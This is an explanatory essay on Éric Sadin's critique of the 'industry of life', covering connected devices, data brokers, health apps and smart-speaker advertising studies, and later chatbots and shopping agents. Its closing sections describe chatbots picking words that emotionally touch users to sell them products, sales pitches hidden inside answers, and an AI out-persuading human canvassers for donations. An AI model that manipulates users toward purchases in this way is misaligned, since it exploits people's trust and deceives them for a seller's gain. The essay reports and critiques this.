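# Éric Sadin on the "industry of life" and the monetization of existence

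## Who Éric Sadin is and what he means by an industry of life

The industry of life (*industrie de la vie*) is the French essayist Éric Sadin's name for an economy that uses the moments of people's lives as both its raw material and its market. Companies in this economy record what people do, where they go and the state of their bodies, and use these records to sell them things. Sadin set out the idea in *La silicolonisation du monde* (2016), a book about the worldwide spread of Silicon Valley's business model and outlook. The idea is part of his wider critique of the data economy, in which businesses collect and analyse data and earn money from services or advertising based on them.

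Sadin came to technology from the arts. He ran theatres in Châteauroux and Roanne when he was young, and from 1999 to 2003 he edited *éc/artS*, a review of art and new technology, according to the biographical note in Donguy's *Éric Sadin, Softlove* (2018). He has since lectured regularly at Sciences Po in Paris, as the Berlin arts centre HKW notes in *Éric Sadin* (2019). Two essays led up to the 2016 book. *L'humanité augmentée* (2013) dealt with the growing role of digital systems in governing people and things, and *La vie algorithmique* (2015) with how data are captured and searched for patterns of behaviour, according to summaries that IHU (2020), a Brazilian university institute, printed with one of his interviews. His later books turn to artificial intelligence. His polemical writing divides opinion. Libération (2025) reported that some see him as a prophet of doom and others as a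 whistleblower of unusual foresight.

### Life in place of objects

Nineteenth-century industry turned cotton and iron into goods. Donguy contrasts this with technoliberalism, Sadin's word for the present form of capitalism, which aims to industrialize life itself. It does this through connected objects, such as watches, scales and thermostats, that collect data and send it over a network. Dalponte (2019), in *Oro digital en el capitalismo tardío*, a review of the Spanish edition, makes the same distinction in Marx's vocabulary, writing that surplus value used to come from manufactured goods and now comes from capitalizing on any aspect of daily life. Factories still make the connected objects, but the profit that concerns Sadin starts once people use them.

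In an interview with Jean-Christophe Féraud in the newspaper *Libération* on 20 October 2016, Sadin spoke of "ce que je nomme une «industrie de la vie»" ("what I call an 'industry of life'"), which seeks to profit from even our smallest gestures. The Fédération CGT des Sociétés d'Etudes, a French trade-union federation, reprinted the passage in a newsletter. A library summary of Sadin's book ends with the same phrase, and he devotes the third of the book's five parts to the idea.

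The *Libération* passage also summarizes the argument. Sadin says that sensors are spreading everywhere and that every surface will eventually be online, including bodies, homes, vehicles, streets and workplaces. Together, he says, they will produce a complete record of how people behave, which will let businesses attach themselves to every moment of existence and enter every area of life. Most of this is in the future tense. In 2016 Sadin was describing a trend, and much of the industry of life was a forecast.

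In an extract from the book that appeared as *La inteligencia artificial* (2019), Sadin imagines a self-driving car with software that reads the passengers' faces, gauges their physical or psychological state and perhaps follows their conversation. If it detects fatigue, it may suggest stopping at the nearest pharmacy, or at a hotel or restaurant that fits the passengers' profile. The car thus turns a tired face, which had no commercial value before, into an opportunity for a sale. The monetization of existence is this conversion of everyday acts, bodily states and habits into data that bring in money. Health trackers and smart homes can collect more of this data than any car.

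Sadin sums up his argument in the sentence "La economía del dato es la economía integral de la vida integral" (the data economy is the integral economy of integral life; p. 28 of the Spanish edition, quoted in Negro's review of *La silicolonización del mundo* (2019)). In Spanish, as in French, *integral* means whole or complete. An integral economy covers everything, so any gesture may yield a profit. Integral life is life in all its parts, including the intimate ones, once devices have made it visible as data. In *Libération*, Sadin also applied the adjective both to the economy and to the record of people's lives, speaking of the "marchandisation intégrale de la vie" (the complete commodification of life) and of a "témoignage intégral de nos comportements" (a complete testimony of our behaviour).

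Sadin connects the two most clearly in an interview with the Argentine newspaper *Río Negro*, which IHU (2017) republished in Portuguese. He says there that technoliberalism seeks the integral, or complete, monetization of life through an equally integral knowledge of human behaviour. Such knowledge may not always lead to a sale, since a company may know that a customer sleeps badly and have nothing to sell that the customer wants. Sadin himself doubts that the knowledge can ever be complete. In the same interview he calls the understanding of life through data reductive, because it hides whatever algorithms cannot handle, such as the life of the senses. "Integral" therefore describes the industry's aim rather than what it has achieved.

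### From the counterculture to the sensor

Sadin tells the prehistory of this economy in stages, which Pizarro Contreras (2021) sets out with page references in *La filosofía de la técnica de Éric Sadin*. It begins with the counterculture of 1960s San Francisco, which sought freer ways to live and reached its height in the Summer of Love of 1967. Clark Kerr, who headed the University of California in the same period, wanted by contrast a "knowledge industry", in which his "multiversity" would train highly qualified professionals for the military-industrial complex. For Sadin, the stabbing at the Altamont festival in 1969 and the death of Jimi Hendrix the following year symbolize the end of the counterculture. The wish for liberation then moved into mathematics and computing and lost its collective side. Individuals would now become free with the help of a personal machine, of which Apple's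 Macintosh was the model.

In an interview with the Argentine magazine *Revista Ñ*, republished by IHU (2018), Sadin recalls that people expected connected computers to produce a more democratic and decentralized society, free of coercive intermediaries. He says they did not see that business could take over the same networks. He describes a rhetorical and ideological "coup d'état" by technicians and engineers.

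The net economy of the 1990s brought business onto the internet. A short-lived "knowledge economy" followed, in which managers loosened company structures to exploit their employees' creativity, with disappointing results. The attacks of 11 September 2001 then turned governments and industry towards national security, and Google, still a young company, became the leading large-scale collector of data from intercepted communications. According to Pizarro Contreras, Sadin thinks this consolidated Google's empire and laid the foundation for the economy that followed.

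Sadin attributes the collection of data to commercial motives as well as security. In an interview on surveillance, summarized in *Tous les articles par Sadin Eric* on the site of the journal *Multitudes*, he names three conditions that came together: a sophisticated technical architecture, an unstable geopolitical situation that made data collection strategic, and a marketing science that tries to predict consumers' desires from the traces they leave.

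The smartphone of 2007 put these elements in people's pockets. An economy of apps and data grew up around it, with quick, individual offers in place of mass advertising. Sadin emphasizes geolocation, because a phone that registers its owner's location can recommend a nearby shop. In an interview republished by IHU, he said the purpose of such recommendations was to get people to consume. The next stage is sensors throughout daily life. A phone, a watch, a mattress and a car together register more than a phone alone.

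Pizarro Contreras usefully cautions that the evolution of capitalism does not fully explain why portable devices became easier to use, processors faster and storage larger. Engineers were often solving narrow problems, and their solutions combined to produce effects that nobody had planned. Sadin's stages show how each phase made the next one possible, but not that anyone was aiming for an industry of life from the start.

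Sadin considers the "age of access" over. In the *Revista Ñ* interview, he uses the expression for the 1980s and 1990s, when the promise of digital technology was connection and people went to the network to find something and then left. Now, in his account, information also flows from users to the network. When the interviewer objects that every new medium has had its detractors, Sadin answers that he could switch off a television advertisement, whereas today's devices are connected and drain information from their users. Screens monitor people, microphones pick up what they say, clothing measures their sweat and toilets analyse their urine. Systems process all this in real time and return it as "services", so the technical and economic processes have become one.

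"Over" is too strong if the claim is about what companies sell. Sadin's own list of Silicon Valley giants in *Libération* includes Netflix, which charges a subscription for access to films. The claim holds up better if it is about where companies can grow. Once nearly everybody is online, the main room for growth is in the hours people spend away from a screen.

### Technoliberalism

Economic liberalism has always looked for new markets, and Sadin argues that digital technology removes the obstacles it used to meet. A manufacturer runs out of customers who need another wardrobe, and a shop has closing hours. Data about behaviour have no such limit, because people keep producing them and each new kind of sensor opens a part of life that commerce could not reach before. Technoliberalism results when liberalism adopts this technology, and its ultimate aspiration, in Negro's summary, is that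 no limit should stand in its way.

Sadin expects emotion to be one of the next areas the industry enters. In the *Río Negro* interview, he cites "emotional computing" and Beyond Verbal, an Israeli company that offers smartphone users an analysis of other people's psychology. He says the industry has decided that it does not yet know enough about individuals and must fully understand the psyche. He calls technoliberalism a higher state of capitalism and places Google among its leaders.

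In *Libération*, Sadin worries about a "civilizational model" with two foundations, the complete commodification of life and the automated organization of society. He links the second to technolibertarianism, his name for the belief that algorithmic systems can order the world better than people can by making decisions together. The car that suggests a pharmacy is an example of both, since it earns somebody money and takes over a small decision. Negro observes that Sadin concentrates on ideological and political effects, compared with an economist of platforms such as Nick Srnicek. Sadin is much more certain about how the industry of life affects human judgement than about how much money it makes.

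### Silicolonization and La French Tech

Silicolonization is Sadin's word for the worldwide, largely voluntary adoption of this model. In *Libération* he defines it as the conviction that Silicon Valley's way of doing business is the unsurpassable horizon of our time and a luminous form of capitalism. The model appeals partly because it seems to have room for everyone, from the visionary founder to the "creative collaborator" and the self-employed.

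*World Siliconization*, an English extract from the book, explains why Sadin speaks of colonization when nobody has invaded. Historical colonizers seized territory by force to exploit its resources and labour, and they met resistance or bought cooperation. Sadin argues that countries now colonize themselves, importing the Silicon Valley model because they believe it to be a universal measure of economic vitality. He identifies two driving forces. One is a body of missionaries made up of industrialists, most economists, universities, think tanks, management theorists and speakers at TED conferences. The other, which he considers the core, is the political class of left and right alike. He argues that politicians stand at the front with the industrialists and are building the spirit of Silicon Valley into public institutions, and he rejects the common complaint that they do not understand digital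 technology and lag behind it.

His example is La French Tech, a label with a red cockerel logo that the French state gives to local start-up clusters. Public money accompanies the label. When Bpifrance, the public investment bank, was created in 2012, it had 600 million euros for start-ups and La French Tech companies, and Sadin says the budget had grown by 2016. He quotes one of the bank's executives, Paul-François Fournier, as saying that "it is necessary to adapt to whatever Silicon Valley does". Sadin mocks the cockerel as stiff and dated, and predicts that the American eagle will eat it. More seriously, he charges that France, once a major colonial power, now submits enthusiastically to a model that alters its industrial character and dismantles legal and political achievements, some of which it gave to the world.

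The money and the executive's remark are good evidence that the French state wanted an industry on the Californian pattern and paid for it, but they don't show much about what the start-ups sold. An accounting software company could carry the cockerel without recording anyone's sleep, so Sadin needs a further argument to get from subsidies for start-ups to an industry of life. He also dismisses in advance the reply that each country adapts the model to its own habits. He calls such differences a "local tonality" and claims that only the main structure counts, but gives little support for this.

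Sadin ultimately bases his use of the word "colonization" on what people lose. He draws on Frantz Fanon, the psychiatrist and theorist of decolonization, who linked colonial rule to mental disorder through the experience of dispossession. Sadin sees two kinds of dispossession in silicolonization. Societies lose the power to deliberate about a change that their leaders present as inevitable, and individuals lose their independent judgement, because the model works best when people stop deciding freely and spontaneously.

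## How a moment of daily life becomes an occasion to sell

Sadin's fear that people will stop deciding for themselves rests on a commercial process that uses small, ordinary acts. He describes its parts in different places and seldom in order. First, a sensor records an act or a bodily state. A company adds the record to others in a profile, and software interprets it almost at once. The person then receives a suggestion, or a service starts automatically. Whatever the person does next becomes new data, which the company uses to adjust the next suggestion.

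### From the sensor to the offer

In the *Revista Ñ* interview that IHU Unisinos (2018) republished, Sadin lists phones, cars, cameras, scales, microphones and mirrors as objects that hold people's attention and turn it into an economic variable. Most of these are old inventions that a network connection has changed. A mechanical bathroom scale shows a weight only to the person standing on it, while a connected scale also sends it to a company's server every morning, without any further decision by its owner. Sadin also mentions clothes that measure sweat and toilets that analyse urine, which go further because they record things that people may not know about themselves.

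A single weight reading or one night of bad sleep is worth little to a seller, so companies combine records. Sadin says there is now a map of each of our desires and dreams. He told Río Negro (2017) that digital profiles give an ever deeper view of human behaviour, and that the industry tries to sell this information, through platforms, to companies all over the world. His description combines two kinds of business. A data broker sells the records themselves, while an advertising company usually keeps them and charges other firms to reach people who fit a description.

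Sadin insists that the interpretation happens in real time, because a suggestion is worth most while the need lasts. Drawing on Sadin's later book on artificial intelligence, Pizarro Contreras explains that the systems constantly compare records and find correlations that a human analyst would miss. He adds that software that looks for a cheerful face to judge whether someone wants to talk will misjudge a person who is happy without showing it. The self-driving car in Sadin's 2016 book could similarly misread a passenger who is only bored and offer a hotel.

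The next step is the offer. Sadin told Cortes (2020), in an interview for *El País*, that people no longer go to products, because products now present themselves to people. He calls the result a society of automated and personalized recommendation. In the 2020 interview republished by IHU, he says, without giving figures, that economic liberalism suggests the most relevant commercial operation to us almost every second, on a planetary scale.

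In the last step, the system responds. Sadin uses the Greek word *kairos*, the opportune moment, for the power of these systems to react at the right time. Pizarro Contreras gives the example of YouTube, which corrects its next suggestions when a user rates a suggested video badly. With repetition, the error should shrink towards zero. But a company can only learn from customer reactions that it sees. Amazon knows whether a customer bought the book it recommended, while the maker of a scale rarely knows whether the scale's owner bought running shoes.

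### Health: dandruff, scales and toothbrushes

Sadin's shortest health example, from the *Revista Ñ* interview, is an imagined system that notifies a person that they have dandruff and recommends a particular shampoo. No pharmacist or hairdresser is involved. Sadin does not say which sensor would detect the dandruff or who would pay for the recommendation.

Sadin includes connected scales in his list but does not follow one to a sale, so this example is only an illustration. Suppose a man weighs himself every morning, and an app combines the results with the step count from his watch. By June he has gained three kilos and walks less than he did in March. The app offers him a paid diet plan. He dismisses it but opens an article about running, so the app next offers him running shoes. If a shoe manufacturer paid for that placement, the company behind the app earns money whether or not he buys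 them.

The sequence in this example may not lead to another sale. The man may have gained weight because of a new medicine, which the scale cannot detect. He may already own running shoes. Or he may find the graph of his weight useful but ignore every offer, so that the company sells him only the scale.

Insurers can earn money from a bodily habit without recommending any product. In their talk *What your smart devices know (and share) about you*, Hill and Mattu, two journalists who studied connected homes, describe the American dental insurer Beam. It has monitored its customers' smart toothbrushes since 2015, and the data can affect their premiums. This example isn't Sadin's, but it fits the monetization of existence better than many of his own, because the payment depends directly on the recorded act.

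### The home: a mirror and a bedroom lamp

Sadin's example from the home is the cosmetics company L'Oréal. In the 2020 interview, he describes connected mirrors that analyse a face and recommend using one product, consuming another or going to the mountains for a rest. The mirror collects data when people are already thinking about their appearance, and the company that analyses the face also sells the cream. But L'Oréal does not run hotels, so to profit from recommending a trip to the mountains, it would need a partner willing to pay for the customer. Sadin's argument that any gesture can yield a profit depends on such partnerships, and he says little about how they work.

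Sadin had imagined a fuller version in his novel *Softlove* (2014), whose narrator is a woman's digital assistant. In a passage Donguy quotes, the assistant raises the bedroom light gradually in the morning and chooses an extra-soft setting because its records show she slept badly. It accompanies her to work, to the bar and to the supermarket, and advises her on good deals.

Unlike the offers, the automatic adjustment of the lamp sells nothing at that moment. Its commercial value is indirect, since a woman who is pleased with the lighting will keep the assistant switched on and may trust its advice in the supermarket. Similarly, a smart thermostat learns when a household is out and lowers the heating, and the family may never see an advertisement.

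### Comfort and the "user king"

Sadin gives several reasons why people choose to buy these objects. In the *Revista Ñ* interview, he calls the model terribly seductive because it offers comfort, efficiency and even affection, saves time and costs nothing. In the interview with Cortes, he says people find it hard to give up such applications because they trust the applications' judgement. He thinks smart speakers strengthen this bond because talking to them feels natural and almost physical.

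Flattery also matters. As Negro summarizes the 2016 book, Sadin thinks that regular contact with connected devices has made people feel all-powerful since about 2010. He calls such a person the "user king", who lives in a reality that is adjusted to his tastes and resists his wishes less and less. Sadin says explicitly that this is neither deception nor manipulation. The pleasure is real, so the user has little reason to object.

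Two beliefs support the user king. One is that a person can do without intermediaries, institutions and other people's agreement. The other, which Sadin calls the ideology of gratuity, is that we are owed anything that can circulate on a network. Negro reports that Sadin considers both politically dangerous because they encourage people to act only in their own interest.

Free access explains the success of a map or video service better than that of a watch costing several hundred euros. People who pay that much presumably want what the watch does, and some have good reasons, such as a heart condition. Sadin's account hardly allows for a buyer who has weighed the benefit against the loss of privacy and decided to accept that loss.

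Sadin sees other differences from television advertising besides the off switch. A commercial gives everyone the same message, whereas the systems he describes address one person with precise information, such as the time of a meeting or the state of their scalp. These systems are physically close to their user all day and collect more information about them over time, so he considers them much more powerful than undifferentiated advertising. The contrast looks odd today because televisions are now among the connected objects that collect the most data.

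### What companies capture and pass on

Capturing data does not always lead to selling it, nor does selling it always lead to a purchase. The evidence is strongest for capture. For *Information Exposure From Consumer IoT Devices* (2019), Ren, Dubois, Choffnes and colleagues installed 81 connected products, including cameras, speakers, televisions and household appliances, in laboratories in the United States and Britain. They recorded the products' network traffic during 34,586 controlled experiments. Seventy-two of the products contacted at least one company other than the manufacturer. Nearly all the televisions contacted Netflix, although the researchers had never set up a Netflix account on them.

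Many of the outside companies were cloud providers that store information or deliver software for the manufacturer, so the figure does not mean that 72 manufacturers sold data. Encryption also hid much of the content, so the researchers could often see where data went but not what they contained.

Advertising is easier to find on television. For *Watching You Watch* (2019), Mohajeri Moghaddam, Acar, Burgess and colleagues built software that automatically opened about 2,000 channels, the apps that play programmes on Roku and Amazon Fire TV devices. They found traffic to known trackers on 69 per cent of Roku channels and 89 per cent of Amazon channels.

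Manufacturers also track what appears on the screen. In automatic content recognition, the television regularly samples the picture or sound, and the company matches the samples against a library of programmes. Anselmi, Vekaria, D'Souza and colleagues tested Samsung and LG sets in Britain and the United States for *Watching TV with the Second-Party* (2024). The tracking continued even when they used the set only as a screen for another device connected by cable, but stopped when they opted out in the settings. Contrary to what Sadin's comparison suggests, viewers can therefore switch the tracking off if they know it exists and find the right menu.

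In 2017 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, and the state of New Jersey accused the television manufacturer Vizio of recording second by second what people watched on 11 million televisions. According to their complaint, Vizio added details such as age, sex and income and sold the viewing histories to other companies, which used them to measure audiences and target advertising. Vizio paid 2.2 million dollars to settle. The alleged practice closely resembles the sale of behavioural profiles that Sadin described to *Río Negro*.

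Far more health apps can collect user data than researchers have observed transmitting it. In *Mobile health and privacy*, Tangari, Ikram, Ijaz and colleagues (2021) examined more than 20,000 health apps from Google's app store and found code that could collect user data in 88 per cent of them. When they tested the traffic of nearly 16,000 apps, only 3.9 per cent transmitted user information. The true share is probably higher, because automated tests do not use an app as a patient would over months and so miss some transmissions.

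Grundy, Chiu, Held and colleagues (2019) studied fewer apps more closely, with less reassuring results. In *Data sharing practices of medicines related apps and the mobile ecosystem*, they tested 24 popular Android apps for managing medicines, using invented patient profiles. Nineteen of the apps shared user data with outside parties. Of the 55 recipients the researchers identified, 37 collected or analysed data for purposes such as advertising and analytics, and the other 18 provided infrastructure such as cloud storage.

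In February 2023, the FTC alleged that GoodRx, which offers discounts on prescription drugs, had used its customers' health data to target advertisements. According to the complaint, the company compiled lists of users who had bought particular medicines, including drugs for heart disease and blood pressure. It then uploaded their contact details to Facebook to match them with their profiles, and showed them health-related advertisements. GoodRx agreed to pay a civil penalty of 1.5 million dollars and admitted no wrongdoing. The alleged targeting relied on purchase records rather than sensors, but it followed the same steps from profile to personal offer that Sadin describes.

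Iqbal, Bahrami, Trimananda and colleagues (2023) tested the same steps with a smart speaker in *Tracking, Profiling, and Ad Targeting in the Alexa Echo Smart Speaker Ecosystem*. They created artificial users with different interests, had each one use Amazon's voice assistant Alexa in line with those interests, and then visited websites to see how much advertisers would bid to reach them. Advertisers bid up to 30 times as much for these users as for a comparison user who had not spoken to the device. Amazon replied that it does not share Alexa requests with advertising networks. This can be consistent with the higher bids, since Amazon can use the requests to sort people into audiences and sell access to those audiences without sharing the requests themselves.

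### How the makers earn their money

Many makers of connected objects still earn most of their money by selling the objects themselves. Garmin, which makes sports watches, had revenue of about 6.3 billion dollars in 2024, overwhelmingly from hardware. Its watches record heart rate, sleep and movement in great detail, but the customer pays for the watch before the company receives any of this data. This is an ordinary industrial business, though its product is unusually intimate, and the data help to sell the next watch.

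Peloton, which makes connected exercise bikes, earned about $1.7 billion of its $2.7 billion in revenue from subscriptions in the 2024 financial year. Customers pay mainly for exercise classes, so a large part of this business still belongs to the "age of access".

Televisions support Sadin's argument much better. In the third quarter of 2021, Vizio made a gross profit of 57.3 million dollars from its platform business, which includes advertising, subscriptions and viewing data, more than twice the 25.6 million it made from selling devices. Walmart, the largest American retailer, completed its purchase of Vizio in December 2024 for about 2.3 billion dollars, having said it wanted to expand its advertising business. A retailer that owns the screen can compare the advertisements people see at home with what they buy in its shops, while the maker of a scale has to guess at that connection.

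Law can also block a step. When the European Commission approved Google's purchase of the fitness-tracker company Fitbit in December 2020, it barred Google from using Europeans' health data from Fitbit devices for advertising for ten years. The condition shows that the regulator took the danger Sadin describes seriously, and it bars the world's largest advertising company from making the most obvious use of its popular health tracker in Europe.

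The market grew less smoothly than the talk of sensors on every surface implied. Cap Digital's *Living Things* (2018), a review by a French digital-industry cluster, reported that smartwatch sales were growing more slowly than hoped a few years earlier, and that innovation in home products for security, remote monitoring and heating had slowed. Smartwatch sales have since recovered, and Garmin's revenue nearly doubled between 2018 and 2024. Sadin was aware of how speculative the business was, writing in the extract from his 2016 book that no industrial movement had ever relied so heavily on conjecture relative to "confirmed realities and patent results". His own forecast also relied on conjecture, since he took much of it from the industry's promises.

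### Whether the suggestion causes a purchase

The weakest evidence concerns the final sale. Advertisers' high bids for Alexa users show that they expect these users to buy, but they may be wrong. Even when a purchase follows a suggestion, it might have happened without it. *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness* (Blake, Nosko and Tadelis, 2015) demonstrated this problem at eBay. When the company stopped paying for advertisements beside searches for its own name on one search engine, 99.5 per cent of the lost clicks came back through the ordinary search results, so it had been paying to reach people who would have visited anyway. Search advertising differs from a talking speaker, but a company that recommends shampoo to someone with dandruff also can't be sure that it caused the sale, because that person may have been about to buy some already.

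Alexa is the best test of Sadin's idea in the home, because Amazon made the speaker, processed the requests, knew the customer's purchases and ran the shop. Mattioli's *Wall Street Journal* investigation, *Alexa Is in Millions of Households* (2024), reported that Amazon's devices business, which also included Kindle readers and Fire TV devices, lost more than 25 billion dollars between 2017 and 2021. Amazon sold devices cheaply and justified the losses with an internal measure called "downstream impact", which credited a device with what its owner later spent at Amazon. Its managers were in effect betting that the profit would come from those later purchases, as Sadin argues.

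The speaker was present at many moments of daily life, but customers mostly asked it for music, timers and the weather. *The Reality Behind Voice Shopping Hype* (Anand, 2018), published in *The Information*, reported that only about 2 per cent of people with Alexa devices had bought anything by voice that year, and that about nine in ten of those who tried it did not do so again. Shoppers find it hard to choose between products they can't see, and they can't easily compare prices when they hear only one recommendation.

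The losses don't refute Sadin completely. A household may order more from Amazon after years of living with its speaker, and the voice-shopping figure would not include orders placed later on a phone. Amazon could also use what it learned from Alexa in its advertising business, whose revenue is not counted in the devices unit's results. Both figures also date from before Amazon rebuilt Alexa around conversational AI in 2025. But they do show that a company can have the sensor, the profile and the shop, and still fail for years to earn enough from the moments it records to cover the cost of the device.

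## From connected objects to AI that advises and buys

Alexa mostly took orders from its owners, but in his books since 2016, Sadin is more concerned with machines that give people instructions. Sensors matter less in these books than in *La silicolonisation du monde*, and advice and conversation matter more.

### Truth as an instruction

*L'Intelligence artificielle ou l'enjeu du siècle* (2018) is about the authority that people grant to computers, which Sadin calls an "aletheic" power, after *aletheia*, the Greek word for truth. In an article for the Argentine newspaper *Página/12*, Sadin (2018) explains that Greek philosophers used the word for how things really are, as opposed to how they appear. AI systems are now meant to reveal this reality, including parts of it that people had not noticed. A connected scale only displays a weight, whereas an app with aletheic power would tell its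 owner that he is becoming unfit and ought to eat differently.

In an interview with Carmona (2020), Sadin distinguishes truth in this sense from exactness. An exact result is meant to describe a state of affairs. A truth, he says, also calls for action, so anyone who states one is already telling others what to do. This argument leaves out a step, because somebody has to set a goal before a measurement can become an instruction. Three extra kilos are a reason to diet only for someone who wants to be lighter, and a doctor might welcome them in a patient recovering from an illness. If the company behind the app sets the goal, its commercial interests can shape the advice.

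Sadin ranks the instructions by force. The mildest is incitement, as when a digital assistant recommends a diet. Prescription is stronger, and his example in *Página/12* is the granting of a bank loan. The strongest is coercion, which he expects in workplaces where systems dictate workers' movements. He gave Carmona similar examples, including a sports-coaching app that suggests a food supplement and recruitment software that picks candidates.

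Only the advice about the diet and the supplement could involve selling something to the person who receives it. Banks and employers use such software to make their own decisions. Much of the 2018 book therefore has little to do with the monetization of existence. Sadin's wording allows for this, since he describes a society that analyses the smallest event to make money from it or put it to some other practical use.

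In Pizarro Contreras's reading of the book, people follow the advice partly because it meets their expectations so well and partly because a scientific culture assumes that anything with a number is true. Speech makes the advice harder to ignore. Sadin pointed out to Carmona that machines were acquiring speech just as people began to rely on them for the truth. He predicted a "competition for presence", in which every company would try to be always at people's side and point out the right action whenever an occasion arose.

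### Flattery and life on screens

*L'Ère de l'individu tyran* (2020) extends the idea of the "user king" to social media. In *Twitter*, an extract from the book, Sadin (2022) describes followers, likes and retweets as small rewards that make people feel important. These rewards bring them back to the platform, whose business depends on their return.

In *La Vie spectrale* (2023), Sadin turns to what people do on screens. He told Sarchman (2024) that he wanted to analyse the "pixelization" of life during the Covid lockdowns and Facebook's change of name to Meta in October 2021. Meta was then promoting the metaverse, a set of shared virtual worlds that people would enter with a headset. Sadin sees this as an industrial project to fit life to the screen, with systems that suggest actions, take over decisions and anticipate desires. The move has a commercial advantage, because a company that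 runs a whole virtual environment can record everything people do there, whereas in the physical world it needs a separate device for the bedroom, the bathroom and the car.

Sadin calls this a "capitalism of the fixation of bodies", because it makes money from people who sit still. Ramos Castro (2024), who reviewed the Spanish edition, notes that Sadin also writes of a capitalism of "devouring" and of "hyperpersonalization", and objects that these labels leave it unclear whether he means several phenomena or one with variations. The difference matters for how companies make money, because a company can sell entry to a virtual world without personalizing anything, and can personalize offers to people who are out walking. The metaverse has also been a poor business so far, with Meta's virtual and augmented reality division losing 17.7 billion dollars in 2024.

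ChatGPT appeared while Sadin was working on the book, and he told Sarchman he had to adapt it. One passage that Ramos Castro quotes already describes ever more omniscient "ghosts" that give each of us the right word, day and night. Sadin's next book develops that idea.

### Linguistic capitalism

In *Le Désert de nous-mêmes* (L'Échappée, 3 October 2025), Sadin (2025) devotes a chapter to "linguistic capitalism", which he describes in the chapter title as government through words. He explained the term in an interview in Libération (2025) on 18–19 October. Sadin had described the industry of life to one of the two interviewers, Jean-Christophe Féraud, nine years earlier.

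In the interview, Sadin says that chatbots are designed to address people as well as to produce text. They interpret how people express themselves and then use "les mots à même de nous toucher" ("the words able to touch us"). He calls this influence sly and says its main purpose is to get people to buy things. For example, if a woman tells a chatbot late at night that she is exhausted and her back hurts, it might recommend a mattress as a chance to rest at last. If a man asks about mattresses in centimetres and kilos, it might recommend the same one and quote its test results.

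Sadin says linguistic capitalism has two aims. The first is to sell people around the world subscriptions to machines that speak in their place. The second is to create an intimate and continuous link between each person and an artificial "oracle" that offers guidance in all circumstances, even serving as a psychological coach. The first aim fits badly with his statement that purchases are the main purpose. A subscription sells access to a service, as in the "age of access" that he had declared over, and a company with enough subscribers could stay in business without selling them products.

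Sadin's account of how language models work is too simple, and it creates another difficulty for his argument. He told *Libération* that a model picks the word that has most often followed the previous one, so it mostly reproduces what people have already written. He calls the result the *thanatologos*, a language of death, and fears that it will make the world uniform. But a machine that gave everybody the same standard phrases could hardly produce words that touch one particular person. A language model actually calculates the next word from the whole conversation so far, and developers train it further on people's judgements of its answers. Its sentences can therefore be conventional and still respond closely to what one user has written.

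In the interview, Sadin speaks of what he calls linguistic capitalism and names no predecessor, but Kaplan had used the term for Google's advertising business in 2014, in *Linguistic Capitalism and Algorithmic Mediation*. Google sells words by auction. An advertiser chooses a keyword such as "vacation" and states the most it will pay for a click. Google multiplies this bid by a quality score from 1 to 10, which depends partly on how often people click on the advertisement, and ranks the advertisers by the result. Even correcting a typing error has commercial value, because few advertisers bid on misspelled words. Kaplan also argued that companies in this economy seek "intimate and sustainable linguistic relationships" with their users, which is very close to Sadin's second aim.

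Sadin had used the expression himself in April 2024, when he warned Sarchman that industrially produced language would leave future generations unable to speak in the first person. Just over a month later, Ertzscheid (2024) also connected it with ChatGPT in *Les IA à l'assaut du cyberespace*. In the *Libération* interview, Sadin adds the idea of the chatbot as a salesman that chooses the words users read, whereas Kaplan describes Google putting a price on the words they type. But Sadin's definition doesn't explain who pays, how much and for what, as Kaplan does.

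### What remains of the idea of 2016

The economic system is still technoliberalism. In *El desierto de nosotros mismos*, the Spanish edition of the 2025 book, Sadin (2026) writes that the digital industry attaches itself to people's lives through systems that make life easier and exploit their laziness. He opens with a fable about nightingales that happily stop practising their songs, without being forced to, once automata can sing for them.

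The fable goes with a change in whom Sadin blames. In a 2018 interview with *Revista Ñ*, he had said that business took over networks that people expected to bring freedom. He now rejects the idea that private companies spoiled a digital emancipation. He argues that the internet fixed people in front of screens from the start, as television had done, and that they liked its conveniences too much to notice what they were losing. This view gives customers a larger part in the industry of life and makes the industry's power depend less on its own plans.

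Companies can also learn people's reasons from what they tell a chatbot. The microphones and the talking car in Sadin's earlier examples already picked up conversation, but mostly as one more signal. The man whose scale could not detect his new medicine may well mention it when he asks a chatbot for advice, and he may also say what he can afford and what he has already tried. A seller would find these details more useful than months of weight readings.

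In *L'IA et les chimpanzés du futur*, a January 2026 review of the book in À contretemps, Sébastien Navarro quotes Sadin's expression "verbe artificiel ordonnateur", roughly artificial speech that puts things in order or gives orders. The expression combines the instructions of the 2018 book with the persuasive language of the 2025 one. Sadin also speaks there of a "total power" that will inspire people's acts, thoughts and relationships, so selling is only part of what worries him.

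### Chatbots that sell and agents that buy

Sadin told Sarchman that in November 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had described the industry's great project as giving everyone a super-assistant that could recommend, advise and make decisions. In September 2025 OpenAI began letting American ChatGPT users buy from Etsy sellers without leaving the conversation, and it charged the sellers a fee. In January 2026 it announced a test of advertising in ChatGPT in the United States. It promised to label the ads, keep them separate from the chatbot's answers and not let them influence those answers.

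If OpenAI keeps that promise, its advertising is closer to Kaplan's linguistic capitalism than to Sadin's. A mattress company that pays to appear below a conversation about back pain is buying a topic, much as it would buy a keyword from Google. In Sadin's version, the sales pitch is in the answer itself, where a user would find it much harder to recognize. A company that earns a fee on each sale has a motive to put it there, but that doesn't show that it has done so.

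AI agents go further by carrying out tasks for a user. OpenAI released one, ChatGPT agent, to paying subscribers in July 2025. It could browse websites and fill a shopping basket, but the user still had to approve any purchase. By then, the agent might have chosen both the shop and the product.

An agent that buys makes part of linguistic capitalism unnecessary. Someone who tells an agent to reorder coffee reads no sales pitch, and the company that runs the agent can profit without persuading them, by deciding which shops the agent consults first. Sadin's 2025 definition concerns people whom a machine persuades to buy, so his 2018 account of systems that decide in people's place fits this case better. But agents could also hurt sellers. A good agent would compare every coffee on the market and ignore the packaging, and a customer who pays for a subscription can cancel if the agent keeps choosing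 badly.

### Whether a conversation can make people pay

Most recent experiments on AI persuasion concern politics, and the closest they come to a sale is a donation. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 and 18 professional canvassers raise money for the charity Save the Children in text chats. A control group chatted about something neutral. The 2,888 participants, including the control group, could then donate any part of a £1 bonus. Those who had talked to the AI gave about 21 pence more on average than the control group, while those who had talked to the canvassers gave only about 7 pence more.

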